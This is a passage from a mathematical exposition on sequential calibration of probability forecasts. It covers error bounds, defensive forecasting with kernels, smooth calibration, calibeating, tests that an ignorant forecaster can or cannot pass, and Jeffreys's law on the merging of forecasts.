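The upper bound of *T*²ᐟ³ stood for more than two decades. Hart notes that a forecaster who rounds the true probabilities to a grid of *N* values needs about *N*³ days to bring her error per day down to 1/*N*. If the chance of rain varies evenly between 0 and 1, she uses each value on about *T*/*N* days, and the frequency of rain on those days typically comes within about 1/*N* of its expected value only if *T*/*N* is of order *N*². Any forecaster has an error of order √*T* on independent tosses of a fair coin, which gives a lower bound. Qiao and Valiant raised it to *T*⁰·⁵²⁸ in 2021.

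Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) were the first to get the exponent below 2/3, in *Breaking the T²ᐟ³ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. Like Hart, they begin with a forecaster who knows today's chance of rain, but she doesn't always round it to the nearest value. Suppose the chance is 0.5 and it has rained too seldom on her "45%" days. If she says 45% again today, she can expect to reduce that shortage a little. Values below today's chance can reduce only a shortage of rain, and values above it only an excess.

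Dagan and colleagues turn the forecasting problem into a game on a row of *n* cells, which stand for forecast values. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell, and the second writes a plus in it for an excess or a minus for a shortage. Before writing, the second player may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs that survive, and the second tries to minimize it. Dagan and colleagues prove that if the second player can keep the number of survivors after *n* rounds down to about *n*¹⁻ᵋ, then a forecaster can keep her error down to about *T* to the power 2/3 − ε/18. They give the second player a strategy that achieves this for some ε above 0, but they do not say how large ε is.

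Their forecaster is as impractical as Hart's, because they too use the minimax theorem to remove the assumption that she knows the chance of rain. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T²ᐟ³⁻ᵋ) Error Bound*, replaces the unknown chance with an estimate and corrects for the resulting mistakes by a method like Blackwell's. This achieves the improvement in polynomial time, about *T*⁷ᐟ² log *T* steps for *T* forecasts. For 1,000 forecasts, that is still about 3 × 10¹¹ steps if the constant factor is near 1, whereas Foster's procedure needs only a short table and a random draw each day.

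In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T²ᐟ³*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. With a simpler strategy for the game with signs, which has an ε of about 0.034, and a less wasteful way to convert it into forecasts, they showed that the expected error is at most a constant times *T*⁰·⁶⁶²⁹⁴²²⁸⁸. They also rely on the minimax theorem, so this bound does not come with an efficient procedure.

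The best lower bound is *T*⁰·⁵⁴³⁸⁹, also from Dagan and colleagues. Reality can force an error of this order without seeing any forecasts, by drawing the whole sequence of weather from a suitable distribution in advance. Even a forecaster who knew that distribution could not avoid the error. The true exponent for the standard calibration error therefore lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. For smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 1/2.

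So far, the progress on the upper bound matters more to theory than to practical forecasting. Ignoring constant factors, it lowers the bound on the error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. The improvement matters less to a forecaster who only needs to be right to within, say, five percentage points, because Foster's procedure with a fixed grid already achieves the 1/√*T* rate that Gupta and Ramdas proved to be the best possible for a fixed tolerance.

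## Forecasts chosen so that a given bettor cannot win

In the Foster–Vohra theorem, Forecaster draws her forecast at random, and Reality must choose the outcome before seeing the draw. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) proved in *Defensive Forecasting* that she needs neither randomness nor secrecy if Skeptic must first announce his stake as a continuous function of her forecast. She can then keep his capital from ever rising, even if Reality sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

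### The rule

At the start of round *n*, Skeptic announces a function *S*ₙ(*p*), the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is *p*. A negative number again means selling. The function must be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast changes the stake only a little. Forecaster then announces *p*ₙ, Reality announces *y*ₙ, and Skeptic gains *S*ₙ(*p*ₙ)(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ). She chooses her forecast as follows:

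- if *S*ₙ(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, she announces such a *p*;
- if *S*ₙ(*p*) is positive for every *p*, she announces 1;
- if *S*ₙ(*p*) is negative for every *p*, she announces 0.

A continuous function that is never 0 cannot change sign, so one of these cases always applies. Skeptic's capital cannot rise in any of them, because he either stakes nothing, pays 1 for tickets that return at most 1, or gives tickets away.

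Suppose Skeptic has studied the satellite pictures, thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, and announces that he will buy 10(0.6 − *p*) tickets if Forecaster's forecast is *p*. Forecaster announces 0.6, adopting his opinion without studying the weather herself, and he buys none. If the forecast at which he buys none is harder to see, she can find it by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.001.

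Leonid Levin proved a similar lemma for tests of randomness in 1976. Takemura found the betting version in 2004, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) uses a fixed-point theorem to extend the betting version to more than two outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues also use a fixed-point argument to set their prices for logical statements. A forecast for many outcomes at once can be hard to compute, so *Defensive Generation* (2026) uses randomization. Its algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a distribution over forecasts at which the bettor's average gain is essentially zero or less for every outcome.

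### Bettors who are too easy to beat

How good the forecasts are depends on the bettor. In the proof of the law of large numbers, Skeptic's buying account has a positive stake whatever the forecast, so a Forecaster who faces only this account announces 1 every day.

If he adds an account that sells, and both accounts bet only a tiny fraction of their money, she announces 1 when there has been more rain than her forecasts implied and 0 when there has been less. If she starts from 0.5, this amounts to repeating yesterday's weather. The errors *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ then cancel from one day to the next, so their sum after *n* days is *y*ₙ − 0.5, which is never more than a half in size. Vovk (2006) remarks in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that the true probabilities would do much worse. On fair coin tosses, forecasts of 0.5 build up a total error of order √*n*. But a forecaster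 who repeats the last toss is wrong about half the time, despite being certain every time. To get sensible probabilities from this method, she needs a bettor whose stake depends on the forecast.

### One bettor in place of many

When Skeptic divides his capital among several accounts, his total stake is the sum of theirs. If there are finitely many accounts and each stake is continuous, the total is continuous too, and Forecaster has to defend against only this one function. Skeptic's total capital never exceeds 1 and no account falls below 0, so an account that starts with a share *w* of the money can never multiply it by more than 1/*w*. With 100 equal accounts, none can grow to more than 100 times its starting amount. Vovk and Shafer caution against mixing too many strategies, because tiny shares mean long delays.

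For calibration, Vovk and colleagues use accounts that each bet only near one forecast value. Two accounts cover 0.7, one that buys and one that sells. Both bet most when the forecast is exactly 0.7, bet less as it moves away, and stop betting a short distance to either side. If Forecaster keeps the mixture of all the accounts from winning, it will rain on about 70% of the days with forecasts near 0.7, provided there are enough such days.

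### Turning past errors into a stake

The mixture has a simple form when every account bets only a tiny fraction ε of its money. Let *I*ⱼ(*p*), between 0 and 1, be how strongly the pair of accounts *j* bets at forecast *p*. If each account starts with 1, the buying account has about 1 + ε Σ *I*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) before round *n*, where *i* runs over the earlier rounds, and the selling account has about 1 − ε Σ *I*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ). Their stakes at forecast *p* are ε*I*ⱼ(*p*) and −ε*I*ⱼ(*p*) times these amounts. The 1s cancel, which leaves

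2ε² *I*ⱼ(*p*) Σ *I*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

Adding up over all pairs and dropping the constant 2ε², which does not affect the sign, gives

*S*ₙ(*p*) = Σ *k*(*p*, *p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), where *k*(*p*, *p*ᵢ) = Σ *I*ⱼ(*p*)*I*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ), summed over *j*.

The kernel *k* measures how similar two forecasts are, and the stake at *p* weights each past error by how similar its forecast was to *p*. Forecaster therefore looks for a *p* at which her errors on similar forecasts cancel out.

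An example uses the kernel *k*(*p*, *p*′) = 1 − |*p* − *p*′|, which is 1 when the two forecasts are identical and 0 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The first three days in the example are wet, dry and wet.

| Round | Stake *S*ₙ(*p*) | Forecast | Outcome | Error *y* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 *k*(*p*, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 *k*(*p*, 0.5) − *k*(*p*, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
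| 4 | *k*(*p*, 0.5) − *k*(*p*, 1) | 0.75 | | |

Before the first round there are no errors, so any forecast would do, and Forecaster picks 0.5. In round 2 Skeptic's stake is positive at every possible forecast, so she announces 1. Skeptic buys a quarter of a ticket at that price and loses the money when the day stays dry. In round 3 she announces 0.5, because the error of −1 at forecast 1 has half weight there and cancels the earlier error of +0.5. By round 4 the errors total +1 at 0.5 and −1 at 1, and they balance at the midpoint, 0.75.

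To see what this achieves over *N* rounds, let *Q* be the sum of *k*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) over all pairs of rounds *i* and *j*, including each round paired with itself. It is large when similar forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Round *n* adds

2*S*ₙ(*p*ₙ)(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ) + *k*(*p*ₙ, *p*ₙ)(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²

to *Q*. The left-hand term is twice Skeptic's gain, which is never positive, and the other is at most 1 with this kernel. So *Q* is at most *N* after *N* rounds. In the example it goes from 0.25 to 0.75 to 1.

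Perdomo and Recht show that a limit on *Q* also limits a whole family of other bettors. If a bettor buys *f*(*p*) tickets at forecast *p*, his total gain or loss over *N* rounds is at most ‖*f*‖√*N*, where ‖*f*‖ is a number that depends on how large and how steep *f* is. For the kernel in the example, a short calculation gives

‖*f*‖² = ½(*f*(0) + *f*(1))² + ½∫*f*′(*p*)² d*p*.

His average gain per round therefore tends to zero, but more slowly if his stake changes steeply with the forecast.

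The guarantee is precise about a single forecast value only when there is a lot of data. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* halves the bound by adding a small term to the stake that pulls forecasts towards 0.5. Suppose a bettor buys one ticket when the forecast is between 0.65 and 0.75, and a fraction of a ticket on either side, falling to zero at 0.55 and 0.85. By Vovk's inequality, with a related kernel, he can gain or lose at most about 817 over 100,000 rounds. If he buys 20,000 tickets in those rounds, their average price is within about 0.04 of their average payout.

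Vovk and colleagues also ran the method on a computer-generated sequence, with a kernel that treats forecasts as similar only if they are within a few hundredths of each other. During 1,000 fair coin tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of the (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule described earlier. They fell fairly quickly during the 1,000 tails that followed, then rose again during 1,000 heads, slowing around 0.5.

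The kernel can compare circumstances as well as forecasts. If it includes barometer readings, a past error counts towards today's stake only when the forecast and air pressure were similar to today's. Forecaster can then respond to any pattern the kernel can detect.

### Why continuity makes the difference

A deterministic forecaster must fail if Reality makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below 0.5. The Skeptic who profits from this buys tickets when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells them when it is 0.5 or higher. His stake jumps from positive to negative without ever being zero, so Forecaster's rule gives her no forecast to announce. A stake that changes continuously from positive to negative, such as 0.5 − *p* tickets, must be zero at some forecast *p*.

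Against this Reality, the forecaster in the worked example announces 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.58, 0.36, 0.54 and so on, approaching 0.5. The Skeptic who buys 0.5 − *p* tickets gains at least half the distance between the forecast and 0.5 each day. But his stake has ‖*f*‖² = ½, so he can gain at most 0.71√*N* over *N* days. The average distance from 0.5 is therefore at most about 1.42/√*N*, which is 0.014 after 10,000 days.

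Like the earlier forecaster who moved between 0.5 and 0.5 − 1/*n*, she is badly calibrated by the strict definition but looks well calibrated to anyone who rounds her forecasts. Vovk and colleagues conclude that an observer with finite precision cannot detect the failure.

Vovk and Shafer defend excluding bettors whose stakes jump by arguing that no computer could carry out such a strategy exactly. A program that reads a forecast digit by digit may find any number of 9s after 0.4 without determining whether the forecast is below 0.5 or equal to it. The strategies they used to prove the classical laws of probability were also continuous. The computability argument is good for forecasts that can be any real number, but weaker for published forecasts, which usually come in whole percentages, because anyone can tell 49% from 50% and act differently on the two.

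### Randomizing against any bettor

By randomizing, Forecaster can still handle a stake that jumps. Vovk derives this from the continuous case by smearing the stake. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or higher. Forecaster takes his stakes at forecasts of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and joins them with straight lines. The smeared stake falls from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.50, so it is zero at 0.495.

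She announces 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability rather than 0.495, because the real Skeptic would buy a ticket at 0.495. If it rains, he gains 0.51 or loses 0.50, and if it stays dry, he loses 0.49 or gains 0.50. His average gain is 0.005 in both cases, half the spacing of the grid. By using a finer grid each day, she can keep the sum of these average gains below any positive number she chooses, however long the game lasts.

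These are the two neighbouring forecasts that Foster used, now applied against every kind of bettor. Vovk and Shafer had already proved that good randomized forecasts exist against any betting strategy if the stake on each round is bounded. Their proof applies Hart's minimax argument one round at a time, with Skeptic's average gain in place of the calibration error.

The result can be stated without assuming that the draws are truly random. Forecaster starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the random number generator at the odds she set for it, never letting her capital fall below 0. For any ε above 0, she can keep Skeptic's capital from ever exceeding (1 + ε) times hers. Skeptic can then get rich only if Forecaster does too, which would be evidence against the generator. If the generator is sound, then by Ville's inequality the chance that Skeptic ever multiplies his capital by 1,000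 is at most (1 + ε)/1,000.

Foster and Vohra's theorem guarantees only calibration. Vovk and Shafer's theorem also protects Forecaster from subtler bettors, such as the one Ville used to expose the weakness of von Mises's collectives. Both theorems require the same secrecy.

### Smooth calibration

How well can a deterministic forecaster do if the judges ignore tiny differences between forecasts? Two measures of calibration do this. The smooth calibration error is

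max over *f* of Σ *f*(*p*ₜ)(*y*ₜ − *p*ₜ),

where *f*(*p*) lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than *p* does. In betting terms, it is the most that a bettor could have won with at most one ticket a day and a stake that changes no faster than the forecast. The calibration distance is the smallest total amount by which someone would have to change the forecasts, after the fact, to make them perfectly calibrated.

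Suppose that for 1,000 days a forecaster alternates between a 0.49 and a 0.51 chance of rain, and it rains every time she says 0.49 and never when she says 0.51. Her ordinary calibration error is 510. Changing every forecast to 0.5 would make her perfectly calibrated, so her calibration distance is at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A smooth bettor's stakes at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so he can win at most 5.1 in total.

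The kernel forecaster already keeps her smooth calibration error low. With the kernel from the worked example, every such *f* has ‖*f*‖ at most √2.5, so her error after *T* days is at most about 1.6√*T*. Perdomo and Recht obtain a bound of the same order with a different kernel.

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) gave the first proof of a bound of order √*T* on the calibration distance, but its forecaster has to solve an extremely large game. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) soon followed with a forecaster that needs only a small table.

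Their method begins with an imaginary forecaster who has an unfair advantage. Each morning she picks two neighbouring values from the grid 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1, and after seeing the weather she records the one closer to the outcome as her forecast. She chooses the pair so that it has not rained too seldom on past days when she recorded the lower value, or too often on past days when she recorded the higher one. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain too seldom for a forecast of 0 or too often for a forecast of 1.

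If it rains, she enters the higher value, where a wet day offsets any shortage of rain. If it stays dry, she enters the lower value, where a dry day offsets any excess. The gap at each value therefore never exceeds 1, and her ordinary calibration error is at most *m* + 1.

The real forecaster keeps this imaginary record and announces either value of the pair. Each of her forecasts is within 1/*m* of the imaginary one, so changing all of them to match costs at most *T*/*m*. Making the imaginary forecasts perfectly calibrated costs at most another *m* + 1, because replacing each value by the frequency of rain on its days changes the forecasts by exactly the ordinary calibration error. With *m* = √*T*, the total is at most

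*T*/*m* + *m* + 1 = 2√*T* + 1.

For 10,000 days that is 201, or about 0.02 per day, whatever the weather and without randomization. Gupta and Ramdas used nearly the same record for their two-value forecasts.

### Why no forecaster can beat √*T*

Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order √*T*, but Qiao and Zheng found that Forecaster can do far better on the smooth measures. When there have been too many heads, she forecasts slightly more than 0.5 until the excess is gone. These small adjustments add little to the smooth measure, so her calibration distance grows only like a power of log *T*. For the general problem, Qiao and Zheng could prove a lower bound of only *T*¹ᐟ³.

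Ji and Gu closed the gap with a Reality that makes these adjustments expensive. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra contributed some of the ideas for the proof. Let *R* be the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. Reality makes it rain with probability

½ + 3*R*/(4√*T*),

so rain becomes more likely after there has been more of it than Forecaster predicted. To bring *R* back towards zero, she must forecast above this raised probability. Her high forecasts are then too high and, by the same reasoning, her low forecasts are too low. A bettor who buys ½ − *p* tickets profits from both.

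If she doesn't adjust, *R* behaves like a random walk. Once it reaches √*T*/3 in either direction, Reality makes every remaining day rainy if *R* is positive and dry if it is negative, so no later forecast can reduce the discrepancy.

Either way she loses an amount of order √*T*. Ji and Gu prove that the expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√*T*/155 and the expected calibration distance at least half of that. Randomizing does not help her, and Reality can fix the weather before the game if it knows her method. The rate is known, but the constants are far apart. For 10,000 days, the lower and upper bounds on the calibration distance are 2.9 and 201.

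Smooth calibration guarantees less than ordinary calibration to people who act on a threshold. A traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 would be wrong every day with the forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) confirms that some guarantees for decisions based on perfectly calibrated forecasts fail for smoothly calibrated ones. One remedy is to add a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. The traveller's chance of taking the umbrella then rises gradually as the forecast passes 0.5, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

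### Bookkeeping instead of foresight

Perdomo and Recht interpret all these results as ways of correcting past errors. The kernel forecaster adds up her mistakes and chooses a value at which they balance. The calculation does not involve tomorrow's weather, and the guarantee holds even if the past and the future are unrelated. If prediction is possible at all, they write, "good prediction is merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping". Vovk and Shafer had similar doubts about the word "prediction" and suggested calling such forecasts descriptions of the past.

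That reading is right about the proofs, but it doesn't make the forecasts worthless. Suppose a rival announces *q* where Forecaster announces *p*, and both pay the squared difference between forecast and outcome as a penalty. Then

(*y* − *p*)² − (*y* − *q*)² = 2(*q* − *p*)(*y* − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The rival's advantage is at most twice what a bettor would gain by buying *q* − *p* tickets from Forecaster. If that bettor can't make money over time, Forecaster does about as well as the rival, even if the rival has insight she lacks. She can therefore benefit from what others foresee, as she did with the Skeptic who had satellite pictures.

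Noarov and Roth (2026) put this into practice in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*. Their forecaster defends against bettors who follow simple rules based on the available data, and against one whose stake depends only on the forecaster's forecast. Her squared error is then nearly as low as that of the best weighted combination of the simple rules, with the weights limited in size. On four real sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, the method had the lowest error on two and came very close to the best competitor on the others. It trained one simple predictor, while each of the standard methods it was compared with trained 100 and took at least 20 times as long per forecast.

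## What passing the tests shows about a forecaster

A forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee calibration by randomizing her forecasts. She can also keep a bettor from winning if he tells her beforehand how his stake will depend on her forecast. Passing these tests therefore seems to be no evidence that a forecaster knows meteorology.

### Calibration and refinement

Suppose again that wet and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster announces 50% every day, and another announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but a traveller can't tell from the constant 50% which days will be wet.

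Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It splits into two parts. Let *f*(*p*) be the frequency of rain on the days with forecast *p*, and write each error as

*y* − *p* = (*y* − *f*(*p*)) + (*f*(*p*) − *p*).

Over the days with any one forecast, the terms *y* − *f*(*p*) add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square the errors and average them:

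average of (*y* − *p*)² = average of (*y* − *f*(*p*))² + average of (*f*(*p*) − *p*)².

The last average is the calibration score, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The average of (*y* − *f*(*p*))² is the refinement score. It measures how much the weather varies among days that got the same forecast, and lower is better.

| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
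|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who alternates between 75% and 25% is miscalibrated, because the event happens on every day she says 75% and on no day she says 25%. But her forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly, so her Brier score is only a quarter of that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

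Anyone can correct miscalibrated forecasts afterwards by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on the days it was given. This removes the calibration score and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Foster and Hart show how a second forecaster can do nearly as well while the forecasts are still coming in. Each time the original forecaster says 75%, the second announces the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she said 75%. They call this "calibeating" because it beats her Brier score by the amount of her calibration score.

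To see why it works, take the *n* days with one particular forecast, and let *a*ᵢ be the frequency of rain over the first *i* of them. The squared deviations from the final frequency satisfy

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *a*ₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/*i*)(*y*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁)².

The total squared error of the running frequencies therefore exceeds the left-hand side by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is no more than 1 + ln *n*. If the original forecaster uses ten values, the excess is at most about 0.056 per day after 1,000 days and 0.001 after 100,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of weather, even if the frequencies never converge.

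The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart also give a randomized procedure that is calibrated and has a refinement score no worse, in the long run, than the original forecaster's. An expert can therefore become calibrated without discarding her knowledge, as she would if she switched to a procedure that uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

However, the Brier score doesn't show who is an expert, because what counts as a good score depends on how predictable the weather is. A score of 0.25 is poor if wet and dry days alternate, but it is the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses. Foster and Vohra (2011) argue in *Calibration* that scoring rules in general are good for comparing two forecasters, but that a tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't say what score a single forecaster should reach.

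### Any test that passes the truth

Perhaps a cleverer test could expose the ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very large class of tests cannot. Suppose a test meets three conditions:

- it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes;
- it reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days;
- if the forecasts are the true probabilities, it passes them with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the true probabilities are.

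If a test passes the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, a forecaster who knows the test can pass it with a probability of at least 95% on every sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather. By Ville's inequality, a betting test that fails Forecaster when Skeptic's capital reaches 20 meets this condition.

With a single day, an ignorant forecaster can pass by giving a 50% chance of rain. The test must pass that forecast whether or not it rains, because either outcome would be quite likely if the true chance were 50%. Over 100 days, saying 50% every day no longer guarantees a pass, because the test can fail that forecaster if every day is wet.

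For longer tests, Sandroni uses a minimax argument like Hart's. If Forecaster knew how Reality chooses the weather, she could announce the true probability of rain each day and pass with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if Reality mixes several distributions, because the mixture is itself a distribution whose probabilities she could announce. By a minimax theorem, she therefore has a single randomized plan that passes with at least the same probability however Reality chooses the weather.

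Keeping the test secret may not help either. Foster and Vohra point out that if Forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely each is, she can treat the secret test as a mixture of known ones. If each of those tests passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, the mixture does too.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the fixed deadline. Their tester may collect data forever and fail the forecaster at any time, provided the decision depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts she has actually made. If the test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with a probability of at least 95%, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 95% as she likes. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) then extended this result to tests that wait for the whole infinite record, as long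 as the test is a Borel function, which covers any test someone might realistically use.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

To catch ignorant forecasters, a tester can demand a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. The tester can then use predictions for histories that never occurred, such as what the forecaster would have said on Wednesday if Tuesday had been wet. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg first showed that such a test can pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and still fail ignorant ones. Olszewski and Sandroni later found one that needs weaker mathematical assumptions. These tests have little practical use so far, because they can take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster, and a meteorologist who works from changing maps and models has no complete theory to submit.

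A tester who already knows something about the process can use better tests. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) assume that the order of the outcomes does not affect the probability of a sequence. Under that assumption, they construct a test that uses only day-by-day forecasts, accepts correct ones and cannot be manipulated. Foster and Vohra describe another test for processes that a forecaster can eventually learn. The forecaster must name a date by which she will know enough to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies, and the tester holds her to that date.

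The minimax argument also ignores how much computation a forecaster needs. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this in 2009 to design a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record. The test treats the outcomes as the binary digits of a large number followed by a list of its factors. If the factors are correct, it fails any forecaster who had not given them a high probability. A forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities will seldom fail, because correct factors seldom appear when their probability is low. But an ignorant forecaster who wants to pass on every sequence must work out the factors before they appear, and no efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer is publicly known.

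A fast tester can check the factors afterwards by multiplying them. A fast Skeptic can't rely on this check, because he has to bet before the digits appear and would need to know the factors already. Fortnow and Vohra's test is therefore stricter than a betting test with the same computing time. This difference is also a reason to ask how much computing a forecaster used. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

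### Comparing two forecasters

If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester can usually find out which. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing the probabilities each gave to the actual outcomes, which amounts to betting against one forecaster using the other's forecasts. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ignorant forecaster's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes so far ever reaches 20 times the informed one's is at most 1 in 20. Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking instead whether each forecaster remains calibrated on the days when the other made a particular forecast. In the alternating weather, the forecaster who always says 50% fails this check, because it rains every time her rival says 100%.

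An ignorant forecaster who knows her rival's method can still avoid detection by copying it. Comparing forecasters is also not guaranteed to expose ignorance when none of them knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if the test is sure to select a forecaster who knows the truth, two ignorant forecasters can each produce false forecasts that pass, without consulting each other.

### Jeffreys's law

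The tests so far can at best show that a forecaster is ignorant. A positive result is that if bettors fail to make much money against either of two forecasters on the same outcomes, the two forecasters' probabilities must converge. Philip Dawid called this Jeffreys's law in 1984, after what he admitted was a distorted reading of a remark by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys.

Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, proves it with a simple pair of bets. Let Forecaster give outcome *y* the probability *p*(*y*), let her rival give it *q*(*y*), and define

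*Z* = Σ √(*p*(*y*)*q*(*y*)), summed over the possible outcomes.

Since √(*pq*) is never more than the average of *p* and *q*, *Z* is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the two forecasts are the same. One bettor plays against Forecaster and multiplies his capital by √(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))/*Z* when the outcome is *y*. His bet is fair at her odds, because

Σ *p*(*y*) × √(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))/*Z* = Σ √(*p*(*y*)*q*(*y*))/*Z* = 1.

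Another bettor plays against the rival and multiplies his capital by √(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))/*Z*, which is fair at the rival's odds for the same reason. The product of the two factors is 1/*Z*² whatever the outcome, because the square roots cancel. Both bettors in effect back the same compromise between the forecasts, √(*p*(*y*)*q*(*y*))/*Z*.

Suppose Forecaster says 0.5 every day and the rival says 0.6. Then *Z* = √0.3 + √0.2, or about 0.9949, and the product of the two capitals grows by about 1.02% a day. After 1,000 days the product is about 25,700. The weather determines which bettor does better, but at least one must have multiplied his capital by the square root of that or more, which is at least 160.

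| Wet days in 1,000 | Capital against the forecast 0.5 | Capital against the forecast 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.006 | 4.3 million |
| 550 | 150 | 170 |
| 600 | 3.8 million | 0.007 |

If it rains on 550 days, both forecasters are equally far from the observed frequency and both bettors do well.

For yes-or-no events, a standard inequality turns the result into a limit on disagreement. If *p*ₙ and *q*ₙ are the two forecasts for rain on day *n*, the logarithms of the two capitals add up to at least

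Σ (*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ)².

If neither bettor's capital ever exceeds 20, this sum cannot exceed 2 ln 20, or about 5.99. The forecasts can then differ by 0.1 or more on at most 599 days, however long the game lasts.

These bets concern only the next day. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023), each forecaster announces probabilities for the entire future every day. When the two disagree enough about some block of coming days, the bettors make the same pair of bets on the whole block and wait for it to end. Either at least one bettor becomes infinitely rich or the largest difference between the forecasters' probabilities for any future event tends to zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a similar theorem in 1962, but they had to assume that one forecaster gave probability 0 to every event that the other did. Vovk's version doesn't need this assumption, though it doesn't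 limit how long convergence takes.

Jeffreys's law can fail under a different scoring rule. In *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, Dawid and Vovk (2009) consider two predictors of fair coin tosses, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1, with the absolute error as the penalty. Every prediction between 0 and 1 then has an expected penalty of 1/2. A third predictor cannot build a lead that grows to infinity over either of them, even though they disagree completely on every toss.

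### The knowledge behind the bets

Jeffreys's law implies that forecasters who pass the tests will largely agree, but they may both be wrong. If both say 0.5 while wet and dry days alternate, *Z* is 1 and the pair of bets makes no money. If the rival knows the true probabilities, however, the bettor against the rival has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Forecaster can then pass the other bettor's test only if her forecasts are also close to the true probabilities on all but a limited number of days.

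An ignorant forecaster can pass every test in Sandroni's class, even though survival requires her to agree with a rival who knows the truth, because she can learn the rival's forecasts from the bettor who plays against her. He needs the rival's forecast to calculate his stake, so if he reveals beforehand how his stake depends on her forecast, she can work out the rival's forecast and copy it. If he doesn't reveal this, and she has no other way to predict the rival's forecasts, she has nothing to copy. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover a bettor who uses barometer readings that she cannot see, because its tests may use only forecasts and outcomes.

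What survival shows therefore depends on whether the class of strategies includes bets that use the relevant knowledge. In the alternating weather, a forecaster who always says 0.5 survives bettors who react only to the price, but not one who knows the pattern. The pair of bets includes such a bettor if the rival's forecasts alternate between 100% and 0% with the weather. *Z*² is then 1/2, and the bettor against Forecaster doubles his money every day while the bettor against the rival keeps his capital of 1. To survive, Forecaster must predict the alternation, whether she discovered it herself or learned it from the bettor's stakes.

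Vovk and Shafer similarly distinguish an unknown probability distribution from one that someone specifies completely in advance. They find very little content in the claim that some unknown distribution governs a sequence, because a forecaster can make almost any sequence look that way. Outcomes can refute a distribution specified in advance, and if they do not refute it, any other forecaster who wants to avoid refutation must agree with its predictions in the limit.

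It makes no difference to a traveller whether Forecaster understands the weather or took her numbers from the bettors, because the forecasts are equally good. But someone considering hiring her to work without those bettors should test her against informed bettors who hide their stakes until she has announced her forecast.

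## Prices for unproved statements: logical induction

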